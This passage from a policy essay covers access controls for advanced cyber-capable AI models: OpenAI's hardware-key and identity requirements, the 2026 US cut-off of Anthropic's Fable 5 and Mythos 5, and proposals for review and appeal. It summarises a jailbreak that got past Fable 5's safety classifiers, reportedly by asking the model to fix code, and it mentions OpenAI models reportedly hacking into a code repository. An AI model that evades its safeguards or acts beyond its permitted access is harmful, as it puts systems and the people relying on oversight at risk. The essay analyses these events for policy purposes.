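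*OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, adds two more groups. People with limited dexterity or vision may struggle with a small device that they have to plug in and touch, and people in some countries may not be able to buy one. A security researcher in either group is no more dangerous than one who can use a key. OpenAI could reasonably say that their accounts are just as easy to steal, which is a reason to offer them another strong authentication method, but its published requirements don't include one.

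### The route for organisations

Organisations don't have to give every employee a key. When OpenAI introduced the June rule, it let them attest instead that their single sign-on system used phishing-resistant authentication. Single sign-on lets employees log in once through their employer to use their other services. OpenAI now says organisation-level access has a separate onboarding process.

Under the April terms, an organisation only had to give its word about its authentication, while an individual's key gives OpenAI cryptographic proof of what kind of device it is. There is a good practical reason for the difference, since a company with 500 security staff already manages their logins and can end a departing employee's access the same afternoon. But a promise is weaker evidence, and because organisations are the ones that can get Red, OpenAI relies on it where a stolen login could do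 the most harm.

OpenAI partly makes up for this with other controls. An organisation needs separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber and must send its requests from approved internet addresses. A thief who copied the organisation's API key would also need access to one of those addresses. This restriction protects software that runs unattended in roughly the way a hardware key protects a person's account.

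One of Forrester's objections was that companies couldn't automate their work if every API request needed a tap on a physical key, but a thief could steal the session if requests didn't need one. OpenAI's setup instructions have API customers send an API key from an approved project, with no tap, so automation works but the risk of theft remains. An address list reduces that risk, but OpenAI's published instructions mention it only for GPT-6 Cyber.

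### Identity checks

A security key protects an account but does not show who owns it. According to Forrester, OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would require identity verification with a government document. It uses such a check for organisations on its API, and an organisation that fails the check keeps the access it already had.

OpenAI verifies individual Trusted Access members through the company Persona. The process includes a government ID, know-your-customer checks like those banks run, and other signals such as the health of the applicant's device, Biometric Update reported. OpenAI rejects anyone the check shows to be under 18. Applicants who fail can try again if the verification flow offers another attempt, and they keep access to ordinary ChatGPT either way.

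Anthropic's identity policy has been in force since 8 July 2026, and users whom the company bans can appeal. This is reasonable, because a ban is far worse for the user than a failed application to OpenAI's Daybreak. OpenAI's refusal to tell rejected applicants what went wrong is harder to justify, although explaining its fraud checks in detail would also help people trying to evade them.

OpenAI's argument for checking documents is partly about fairness. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company wants to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, and that clear, objective criteria such as identity verification would let it admit defenders large and small. OpenAI also hoped to automate more of these decisions over time. Unlike a system of personal contacts, a passport check treats a freelancer and a bank's security chief alike.

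Applicants who pass the check can still be refused, however, because OpenAI also considers their intended use and their ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That ability is a matter of judgment, and an established researcher will find it easier to demonstrate than a student. The criteria are therefore only partly objective, and the rest of the decision depends on whom OpenAI prefers to help.

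### Cost

When OpenAI launched Advanced Account Security, the discounted pair of YubiKeys cost $68, down from a retail price of $126. Many people can comply for less, because OpenAI accepts other compatible FIDO keys for the setting, and Daybreak requires only one physical key if the member also has an eligible passkey. This is a small expense for a professional who already pays for a ChatGPT plan, but it may be a larger one for a student, or for a volunteer who maintains open-source software in a country where the discount doesn't apply.

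Forrester is more worried about what organisations will spend on shipping keys to staff and replacing lost ones. OpenAI's separate route for organisations addresses much of this concern, since a company that already has phishing-resistant logins may not need to buy anything.

Forrester would prefer software passkeys tied to a single device, with secure syncing and continuous checks on account use. The continuous checks are a good idea because they might catch a stolen session, which a hardware key can't. But syncing conflicts with tying a passkey to one device. Somebody can copy a passkey that syncs, and preventing copies was the main thing OpenAI gained by moving to hardware. A software passkey that stayed on one phone would be nearly as secure as a hardware key, but OpenAI rejects those too, presumably because it can't reliably tell them from the ones that sync.

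### Privacy and anonymity

The security key reveals very little about its owner. It makes a different key pair for each account, so two websites can't compare public keys to find out that they share a customer. OpenAI learns from attestation which model of key the member bought. Turning on Advanced Account Security also improves privacy slightly, because OpenAI stops using the member's conversations for training.

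The identity check links a legal name to a record of someone asking for exploits and taking malware apart. That record could look terrible out of context, and a data breach or court order could expose it. Many security researchers publish under pseudonyms, sometimes because they have angered criminals or governments. OpenAI named political dissidents among the people it built Advanced Account Security for, and they have as much reason to avoid handing over a passport as they do to want the key.

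OpenAI could require a hardware key without requiring an identity document. An anonymous account with a hardware key would be hard to steal, and the argument about theft requires nothing more. Without the document, OpenAI would lose the ability to keep out a person it has already banned, and some of the deterrence that comes from knowing who its users are. Those are real benefits, but they belong to a separate argument about accountability, which the risk of stolen accounts doesn't support.

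OpenAI replies that it needs to see who is using its riskiest models and for what. In April it warned that it might limit Zero Data Retention, under which it doesn't keep a customer's requests, for access to these models. It was especially concerned about customers who come through other companies' platforms, where it can see less about the user and their purpose. It has since compromised to some extent. Joining Daybreak doesn't change a customer's retention settings, and an organisation with Zero Data Retention can use GPT-6 Cyber if it sets up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

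Most of that flexibility goes to organisations. OpenAI may vet an enterprise as a whole instead of checking each employee's identity, so a researcher at a large security firm might never send Persona a passport. A freelancer who applies alone must send one, even though they can get only Blue and the firm's researcher may be using Red.

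## The case for government power to order a cut-off

The passport and security-key checks that a developer runs on its customers don't help anyone decide how far to trust the developer itself. Supporters of government power say that officials must be able to overrule a developer quickly when it misjudges its own model. US officials made this case mostly in June 2026, while defending that month's directive, so their general argument is mixed with complaints about Anthropic.

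### Why officials want the power

Developers have a reason to play down flaws in their products. When officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, the model was three days old and the company was racing OpenAI to go public, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. He said officials had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a jailbreak and asked him to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused because he didn't think it was serious. Sacks wrote that Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

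Amodei may have been right about the jailbreak. But his company had a large financial stake in the question, and without the power to order a cut-off, the government would have had to accept his answer. The officials weren't neutral either. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic was suing. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

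Supporters also argue that a review takes longer than an attack. Somebody who finds a jailbreak can post it online the same day, while a court needs time to hear both sides and an agency usually needs months to write a general rule. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive on these grounds. On this view, the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

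It can make sense for officials to suspend a model on fairly weak evidence, because leaving a dangerous model running is a much worse mistake than suspending a safe one. Users of a suspended safe model go without it for a while, but attackers may use a dangerous one to break into hospitals or power companies before anyone can stop them. How weak the evidence can be depends on how much harm a false alarm would do, including to security, since defenders were using these models too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the shutdown stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies.

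Finally, nobody can call back a dangerous capability once it is abroad. With a hosted model, only the answers go abroad, such as working exploit code, a list of unpatched flaws in a bank's software, or a large set of outputs that a rival can use for distillation. Defenders can still patch flaws, and an attacker who has saved some answers can't get new ones after the cut-off. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that on 30 June the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. That comparison would suit a stolen copy of Mythos 5 better than three days of filtered access to Fable 5.

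Officials may also know things about foreign buyers that a company can't find out. This would make them better judges in some cases, but if they don't want to publish what they know, their judgement is very hard for anyone else to check.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic introduced the first version of Mythos in April 2026 to a small group of organisations that could use it to find and fix security holes. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release.

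Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026; Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Both run on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

A source close to Anthropic said the company notified the government of the launch several times and the government didn't object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment after helping to test it, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Both claims come from Anthropic's side. If they are accurate, Anthropic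 wasn't the only judge of its product before launch, which weakens the complaint that developers assess their own products. But they also show why a government might want the power to act after a release, since its own testers can miss things.

On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

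Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. Axios' source at the company said that at 1 pm the government gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic kept them running. A senior White House official later told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

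The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, nearly three hours after that deadline. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). He cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. The regulation he relied on requires such a risk, but he gave no evidence for it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out everybody, and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

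### Partial lifting and full return

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on Sunday 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". He did not mention Fable 5, so the public was still waiting for that model when selected organisations regained access to the more dangerous Mythos 5. Restoring access in this sequence makes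 sense if the government was worried about who could use the model, because vetted defenders are a smaller risk than the public even when their model has fewer safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In his third letter, which Reuters saw, he listed what Anthropic had agreed to do in return (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The company would look for security risks and deal with them before anyone else raised them, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

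Anthropic has committed to giving the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning technical staff to help test them. It will also provide computing power for government research and share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. Some of this continues existing work.

Supporters of the order can fairly count this as a success. Anthropic had refused to act on a phone call, but within 18 days of the letter it had added a new safeguard and promised much closer cooperation. However, the government got those promises by using the cut-off as leverage, and it would probably have got many of them whether or not the jailbreak was dangerous. The concessions show that the power is effective, but not that officials used it for a good reason.

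### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he asked for the bureau's enforcement budget to rise from $122 million to $301 million and didn't mention Anthropic. Members asked about the directive, and S&P Global (2026) reported the answers.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the decision was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", not on "a phone call". When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he said that was the job of another part of the Commerce Department and named the Center for AI Standards and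 Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

Kessler also confirmed that the directive had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but he said that BIS doesn't necessarily follow the same process for an is-informed letter and that the rules didn't require it. He didn't settle whether the statute itself required more.

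Other parts of the government did take part informally. Politico reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were on the calls with Amodei. But joining a tense phone call is different from reviewing a written case and having to sign it. The need for speed explains why nobody held a formal review on 12 June, but not why none followed while the models were off, when the departments would have had more than two weeks to examine Amazon's report.

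Kessler described the restrictions as a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models across the government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). If so, officials cut off the first model before those standards existed, so Anthropic could not have known in advance what standards it had to meet.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, only Fable's safeguards keep the public from Mythos's hacking skills. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that look like dangerous cyber work. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should still reach only harmless material.

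Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic disclosed on 30 June that the model had written exploit code. Its statement on the night of the shutdown had mentioned only minor, already known flaws. That night, Anthropic also described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it.

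Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Its own weaker Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. If a Chinese model could do everything in Amazon's report, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did not deny them that ability.

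Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It doesn't say how many attempts each model needed, or whether its prompts pointed to the faulty part of the code, which would make a known flaw much easier to find. The tests also show only that the answers in Amazon's report were ordinary, and the government could reasonably worry about what else the same technique might unlock. A better test would use the technique to ask Fable 5 for something that only Mythos 5 can do, such as a difficult chain of exploits, and see whether the classifiers stopped it. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but it has not described a test of this kind.

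The company has since proposed a scoring system that helps to explain the disagreement. It would rate a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easy the technique is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. It might score high on the last two, because anybody can ask a model to fix some code. The main gap in the public evidence is how many kinds of attack it works for. An official will be alarmed to hear that a simple request gets past the safeguards of a model with Mythos's abilities, but an engineer who sees that it produced only routine bug reports won't be.

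Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic had chosen her to see the report, but she was staking her own reputation on her judgement. The open letter from more than 80 security specialists also supported the company's position, though its signatories may not have read the report.

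Sacks replied that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. The second point is fair, because a company that advertises its model's dangers should expect officials to take a broken safeguard seriously. But the first assumes that the bypass gave access to the dangerous abilities, which Anthropic denies.

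On the available evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. It named the models it compared and said what they could do. As far as press coverage shows, no official has publicly given an example of something harmful that the jailbroken Fable 5 did and other public models couldn't.

### What the government has kept private

Officials may have had better evidence than they released. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Sam Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the decision and asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard and what would persuade it to restore access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session. The government's assessment was still private when Kessler testified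 almost a month later.

CAISI, which Kessler identified as the body that does the assessing, could help to settle the matter. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but it doesn't say when. If the tests came before 12 June, the government ordered the cut-off despite a favourable finding from its own experts; if they came later, officials may have acted before those experts had reached a view on the jailbreak. CAISI's own account isn't public, and the centre, which has since been renamed, has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, which makes the centre a less independent judge of future disputes.

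The new safeguard has not settled the question either. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted its controls soon afterwards, which is consistent with Sacks's account that it only wanted the jailbreak fixed. It is equally consistent with officials having realised that the problem was small and needing a respectable way to back down.

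### Other reasons for the order

The jailbreak doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards than Fable, and its users were vetted partners who already had access to it, so they had little need to bypass Fable's safeguards. Concern about who those partners were would be a much better explanation.

Officials had such a concern before June. They had considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to Mythos, but held off after Anthropic withdrew that access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026). Semafor reported that the US thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. A person familiar with the matter also told Albergotti that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos.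 Anthropic replied that nobody had raised Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

This suspicion fits the risk Lutnick named in his letter, and officials would have good reason to keep the details secret. But publicly it rests on one unnamed source, and it's odd that the government didn't raise it with the one company that could have checked its logs.

An administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This additional reason would justify a delay even if the jailbreak were trivial, because any public release of a strong hacking model lets attackers use it before slow-moving agencies have strengthened their defenses. But it conflicts with Sacks's promise that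 Fable 5 could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

The reason for an order matters because different reasons call for different remedies. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak in days. It could remove a suspicious partner, as it had already done with the South Korean company, and Fable's hundreds of millions of users would not have noticed. Only the government can harden its own systems. The case for an emergency order is strongest when officials can at least tell the developer, privately if necessary, which problem it has to solve.

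### Has the government used the power again?

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners and delayed the full public launch at the administration's request. CEO Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Nobody lost access they already had, so this wasn't a revocation, and OpenAI received no public order. But Anthropic's best public model was still offline that day, so refusing the request would have been risky.

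In June, an administration official said that no other existing model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model at or above it would have to go through the administration. Kessler came closer to a threat in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked him what would make the next developer come forward under a voluntary system. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the executive order's process. That warning makes the process only weakly voluntary.

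The government's later steps did not turn the June letter into a general rule. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on controls and audits for frontier models, but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. In November, BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also removed an export control on the weights of advanced models, which the administration had already said it would not enforce.

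By December 2026, there seem to have been no public reports of a second order cutting off a model. This is good evidence that the government hasn't cut off another widely used model, because millions of customers would notice, but much weaker evidence about models that haven't launched. BIS sends is-informed letters privately, and a developer that received one before a release could simply announce a delay.

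## The case for revocation only under fixed rules and review

Many critics of the June directive accept that a government should be able to switch off a dangerous model, but they object to officials doing it by private letter. They want the government to publish its grounds beforehand, give notice and reasons, cut off no more people than the danger requires, and let someone other than the first decision-maker hear an appeal. A customer banned by a developer can ask the developer for the same things.

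### What Anthropic and Congress asked for

Anthropic endorsed a government power to block models before it received the directive. On 10 June, two days before the directive, Amodei published an essay calling for a legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the framework he published alongside the essay to the testing regime of the US aviation regulator. If a model failed its tests, the government could block its release, or reverse the release if it had already happened. OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days before Amodei's essay, gave its evaluator no power to block anything.

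Amodei also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" (quoted in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the directive had a plausible legal basis, but he calls it "standardless" and wants Congress to set proper standards and a defined process. Anthropic would gain something from such a regime, since a large developer can afford mandatory testing more easily than a start-up can. Axios expected the proposal to revive accusations that the company wants strict rules to lock in its dominance.

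The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asked about procedure as well as evidence, without calling the directive unlawful. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, they asked which laws the department was relying on and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that Congress requires for controls on emerging technology. They also asked whether officials had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem, and who in the administration could restore access. If the department planned to control other models this way, they wanted to know whether it would first consult the public on a general rule.

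The office of Rep. Bob Latta had raised a similar concern in an earlier letter. Responding to reports that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, it called for "clear, consistent criteria" on when to expand, limit or delay access.

### What goes wrong without these protections

If the grounds for a cut-off aren't published, a developer can't tell what to fix before launch, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat the developer like its rivals. Trump's executive order of 2 June gave agencies 60 days to define which frontier models it covered, according to Mondaq, so the directive came about seven weeks before that definition was due. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Officials may not have been punishing Anthropic, but they can't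 easily show that without a published test. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, how a developer can remove it, and whether other models are likely to have the same problem.

Fixed grounds also help officials who have to decide under pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a level the exchange set in advance. The equivalent for a model might be a published score for jailbreak severity, like the one Anthropic has since proposed.

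Notice gives the developer time to fix the problem and its customers time to prepare. Officials talked to Anthropic for hours before sending the letter, but users heard nothing until the models were being shut off. A firm that ran its weekend security checks on Fable 5 would have had to find and test a replacement on a Friday night. By contrast, OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, and the two sides settled before any developer lost a model.

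A company that doesn't know the reason for an order may defend itself against the wrong charge. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It had read a report that it believed had prompted the order, and most of its statement that night defended Fable 5's safeguards. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a risk of military-intelligence use without explaining which such uses the models made possible. If the government was worried about a partner with links to China, Anthropic was defending the wrong model.

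The directive was also much broader than its stated reason. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, as the Harvard Law Review notes. The directive covered all foreign nationals and in practice cut off Americans too. Anthropic had vetted its Mythos partners by 12 June, so officials could probably have exempted at least the uncontroversial ones from the start, instead of two weeks later.

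Finally, whoever makes a decision has a stake in its being right. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to football, where players don't call their own fouls. They focus mainly on who can stop a developer, but the argument applies equally to whoever does the stopping. They also point out that outsiders who check AI laboratories can usually only ask, warn or publish. An appeal body with only those powers could agree with a banned user but not restore the account.

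### Three decisions compared

| Requirement | June directive | OpenAI's security-key rule | OpenAI's bans for detected misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | A public regulation, but no standard for AI models | Yes, a list of technical requirements | Yes, though "reasonable" belief in a breach is enough |
| Notice | A few hours for Anthropic, none for users | At least 54 days | None reported in the July 2026 campaign |
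| Reasons | A general risk, with no written evidence | Yes, and the member can check them | Hard to give when the evidence is a pattern across many accounts |
| Proportionate scope | No, everyone lost both models | Mostly, since members keep ordinary ChatGPT | Possible, since OpenAI restricted some accounts and suspended others |
| Appeal to someone else | A licence application to the same department, or a lawsuit | No, members reapply to OpenAI | No, OpenAI hears the appeal |

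The security-key rule does best because it depends on something the member can verify and usually change. Its main weakness is that it also downgrades people who want to comply but can't. For all three decisions, the only outside appeal is to a court. This matters less for the key rule than for a misuse ban, because the key rule leaves little to judgement.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

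EU law already provides for the withdrawal of AI models. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also ask for safety measures, but under a stricter test: an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. Oddly, the text sets no equivalent test for withdrawing a model, which is a much bigger step.

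The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before asking for anything. If the provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The US government also ended its dispute with Anthropic by accepting commitments, but only after Fable 5 had been unavailable for more than two weeks.

The Act also gives providers procedural rights under *Article 94*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. These rights come from Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which governs product safety checks. An authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company what remedies it has and how long it has to use them. It must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In urgent cases the authority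 can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

These rights would have addressed several of Anthropic's complaints, but they have two gaps. The authority that makes an urgent decision also reviews it, so a company that wants an independent review has to go to court. And only the provider has the right to a hearing, even though a customer who built a business on the model may have more to lose.

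The Commission has also proposed more detailed procedures, which, according to the law firm CMS, would give companies a right to be heard and to see the Commission's file in cases that may end in fines. If those safeguards apply only to fines, a provider facing a fine could see more of the evidence than one facing withdrawal of its model.

### Do European rules on bans cover chatbots?

The EU's Digital Services Act does more for individual users. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store material that users give them, to give reasons when they suspend someone for content that is illegal or breaks their terms. Article 20 requires online platforms, which also show that material to the public, to hear complaints about these decisions free of charge. A user who is still unhappy can go to a certified body outside the company. Someone banned from a social network over a post would normally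 have all of these rights.

ChatGPT users probably don't have most of the rights that the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). It classed Reddit and Roblox as platforms because their users publish material for others to see. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU, far above the threshold of 45 million (Burges Salmon, *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*). The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society by January 2027, but the complaint procedure in Article 20 is for platforms.

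Article 14 requires all intermediaries, including search engines, to publish any restrictions on what users can submit and to enforce them objectively and proportionately. ChatGPT users therefore have some protection against secret rules and excessive punishments, but no clear right to an explanation or an appeal.

A banned user could argue that ChatGPT is also a hosting service because it stores their chats. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which leaves some room for this argument. Even if it succeeded, it would help only people whom OpenAI had banned over something they submitted. A similar argument against Anthropic would not help a company that lost access to Claude because its owner is Chinese, since Article 17 doesn't cover exclusions based on ownership.

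### When notice and reasons do harm

Advance notice can help an attacker, since somebody who has stolen a Trusted Access account would use ten days' warning to produce as many exploits as possible. Notice works much better when access is withdrawn because of the customer's status. A subsidiary with a Chinese parent could also misuse its last few weeks of access, but Anthropic served some of these companies until September 2025 without treating them as an emergency, so a short transition would have added little risk.

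Giving suspended users detailed reasons can show attackers how to avoid detection. If OpenAI had told every user it suspended in July what connected their accounts, the organisers of the extraction campaign could have changed that and started again. OpenAI could still tell each user which rule they broke and when, and show the rest of the evidence to a reviewer who agreed to keep it secret.

Governments can use the same arrangement, as in the classified session that the four House members offered Lutnick. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify the contents of a decision record but never its existence, and they propose that anyone who withholds part of it should say why and for how long. A secret review is still worse for an innocent user than an open one, because the reviewer may not know to ask about something the user could have explained at once, such as a classroom exercise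 that led to the suspicious requests.

Fixed rules also take a long time to write. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes political institutions as very slow to respond to AI, yet his own proposal would depend on them. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's plan would need to work, including definitions of its thresholds, did not exist yet. Once the rules exist, however, they should make emergency decisions faster. If officials had already agreed on what counts as a dangerous jailbreak, they would have had less to argue about on 12 June.

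### Acting first and reviewing soon after

The usual compromise is to let officials act immediately but require them to review the decision by a deadline. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a detailed example. Ted Lieu, who had signed the June letter, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, after OpenAI admitted its models had hacked into a major code repository, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).

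Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could respond to a serious incident with any proportionate order, from the suspension of one account to a complete shutdown. The developer would have to tell users how the order might affect them. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The developer could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

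On that timetable, Anthropic would have had to appeal by the evening of Sunday 14 June, and the secretary would have had to answer by 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 returned. But the bill treats silence as a refusal, so an official who wanted to keep the model off could ignore the appeal. The bill also sets no deadline for the court. A better rule would be for the order to lapse unless the secretary confirmed it with written reasons by the deadline. A dangerous model could then come back because an office missed a date, so a judge should be able to grant a short extension.

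The bill also lets only the developer appeal, so a user whose account the secretary ordered suspended would be notified but get no hearing. The power is triggered mostly by incidents outside structured tests in which a model gets out of control or hides what it is doing. A jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers would probably not count. People who share Sacks's view of Fable 5 would call this a serious gap, because the government would have to wait for a real incident before it could act.

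Even a week's suspension could be very expensive for a small company whose product runs on the model. Acting before a review is therefore easiest to defend when officials have evidence of a severe and immediate danger and begin with the narrowest measure likely to contain it.

### What a company owes its customers

In the United States, the constitutional right to due process protects people from the government, not from private companies. A software company can generally choose its customers, within limits such as discrimination law, and its contracts govern most other aspects of the relationship. OpenAI's contract with its vetted cyber customers leaves suspension decisions to the company's "sole discretion", so those customers can expect little process under it.

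Anthropic's position is awkward because it asks the government for protections that it doesn't give all its own customers. It announced its ownership rule without a transition period or an appeal procedure, and it hears appeals against its own bans. It could fairly reply that it has much less power than a government. A customer that Anthropic refuses to serve can go to a competitor, whereas the Commerce Department can stop a company from serving its customers and threaten it with criminal penalties.

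That reply works only if a competitor offers something comparable, as one does for most jobs. Anthropic's own tests suggested that several models could do everything in Amazon's report. But the hardest security work calls for models like Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber, and there is much less choice among those. A security-testing firm that lost access to both companies' best models might struggle to compete for contracts, even if it could still use other chatbots.

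The law has long treated suppliers differently when their customers have few alternatives. Railways and telephone companies, for example, have had to serve the public on reasonable terms. A developer with few real competitors could reasonably owe its customers an explanation and an outside appeal before it bans them permanently, though it could suspend them in the meantime. Its duty should not extend to serving everyone, because it would be reckless to make developers give everyone a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

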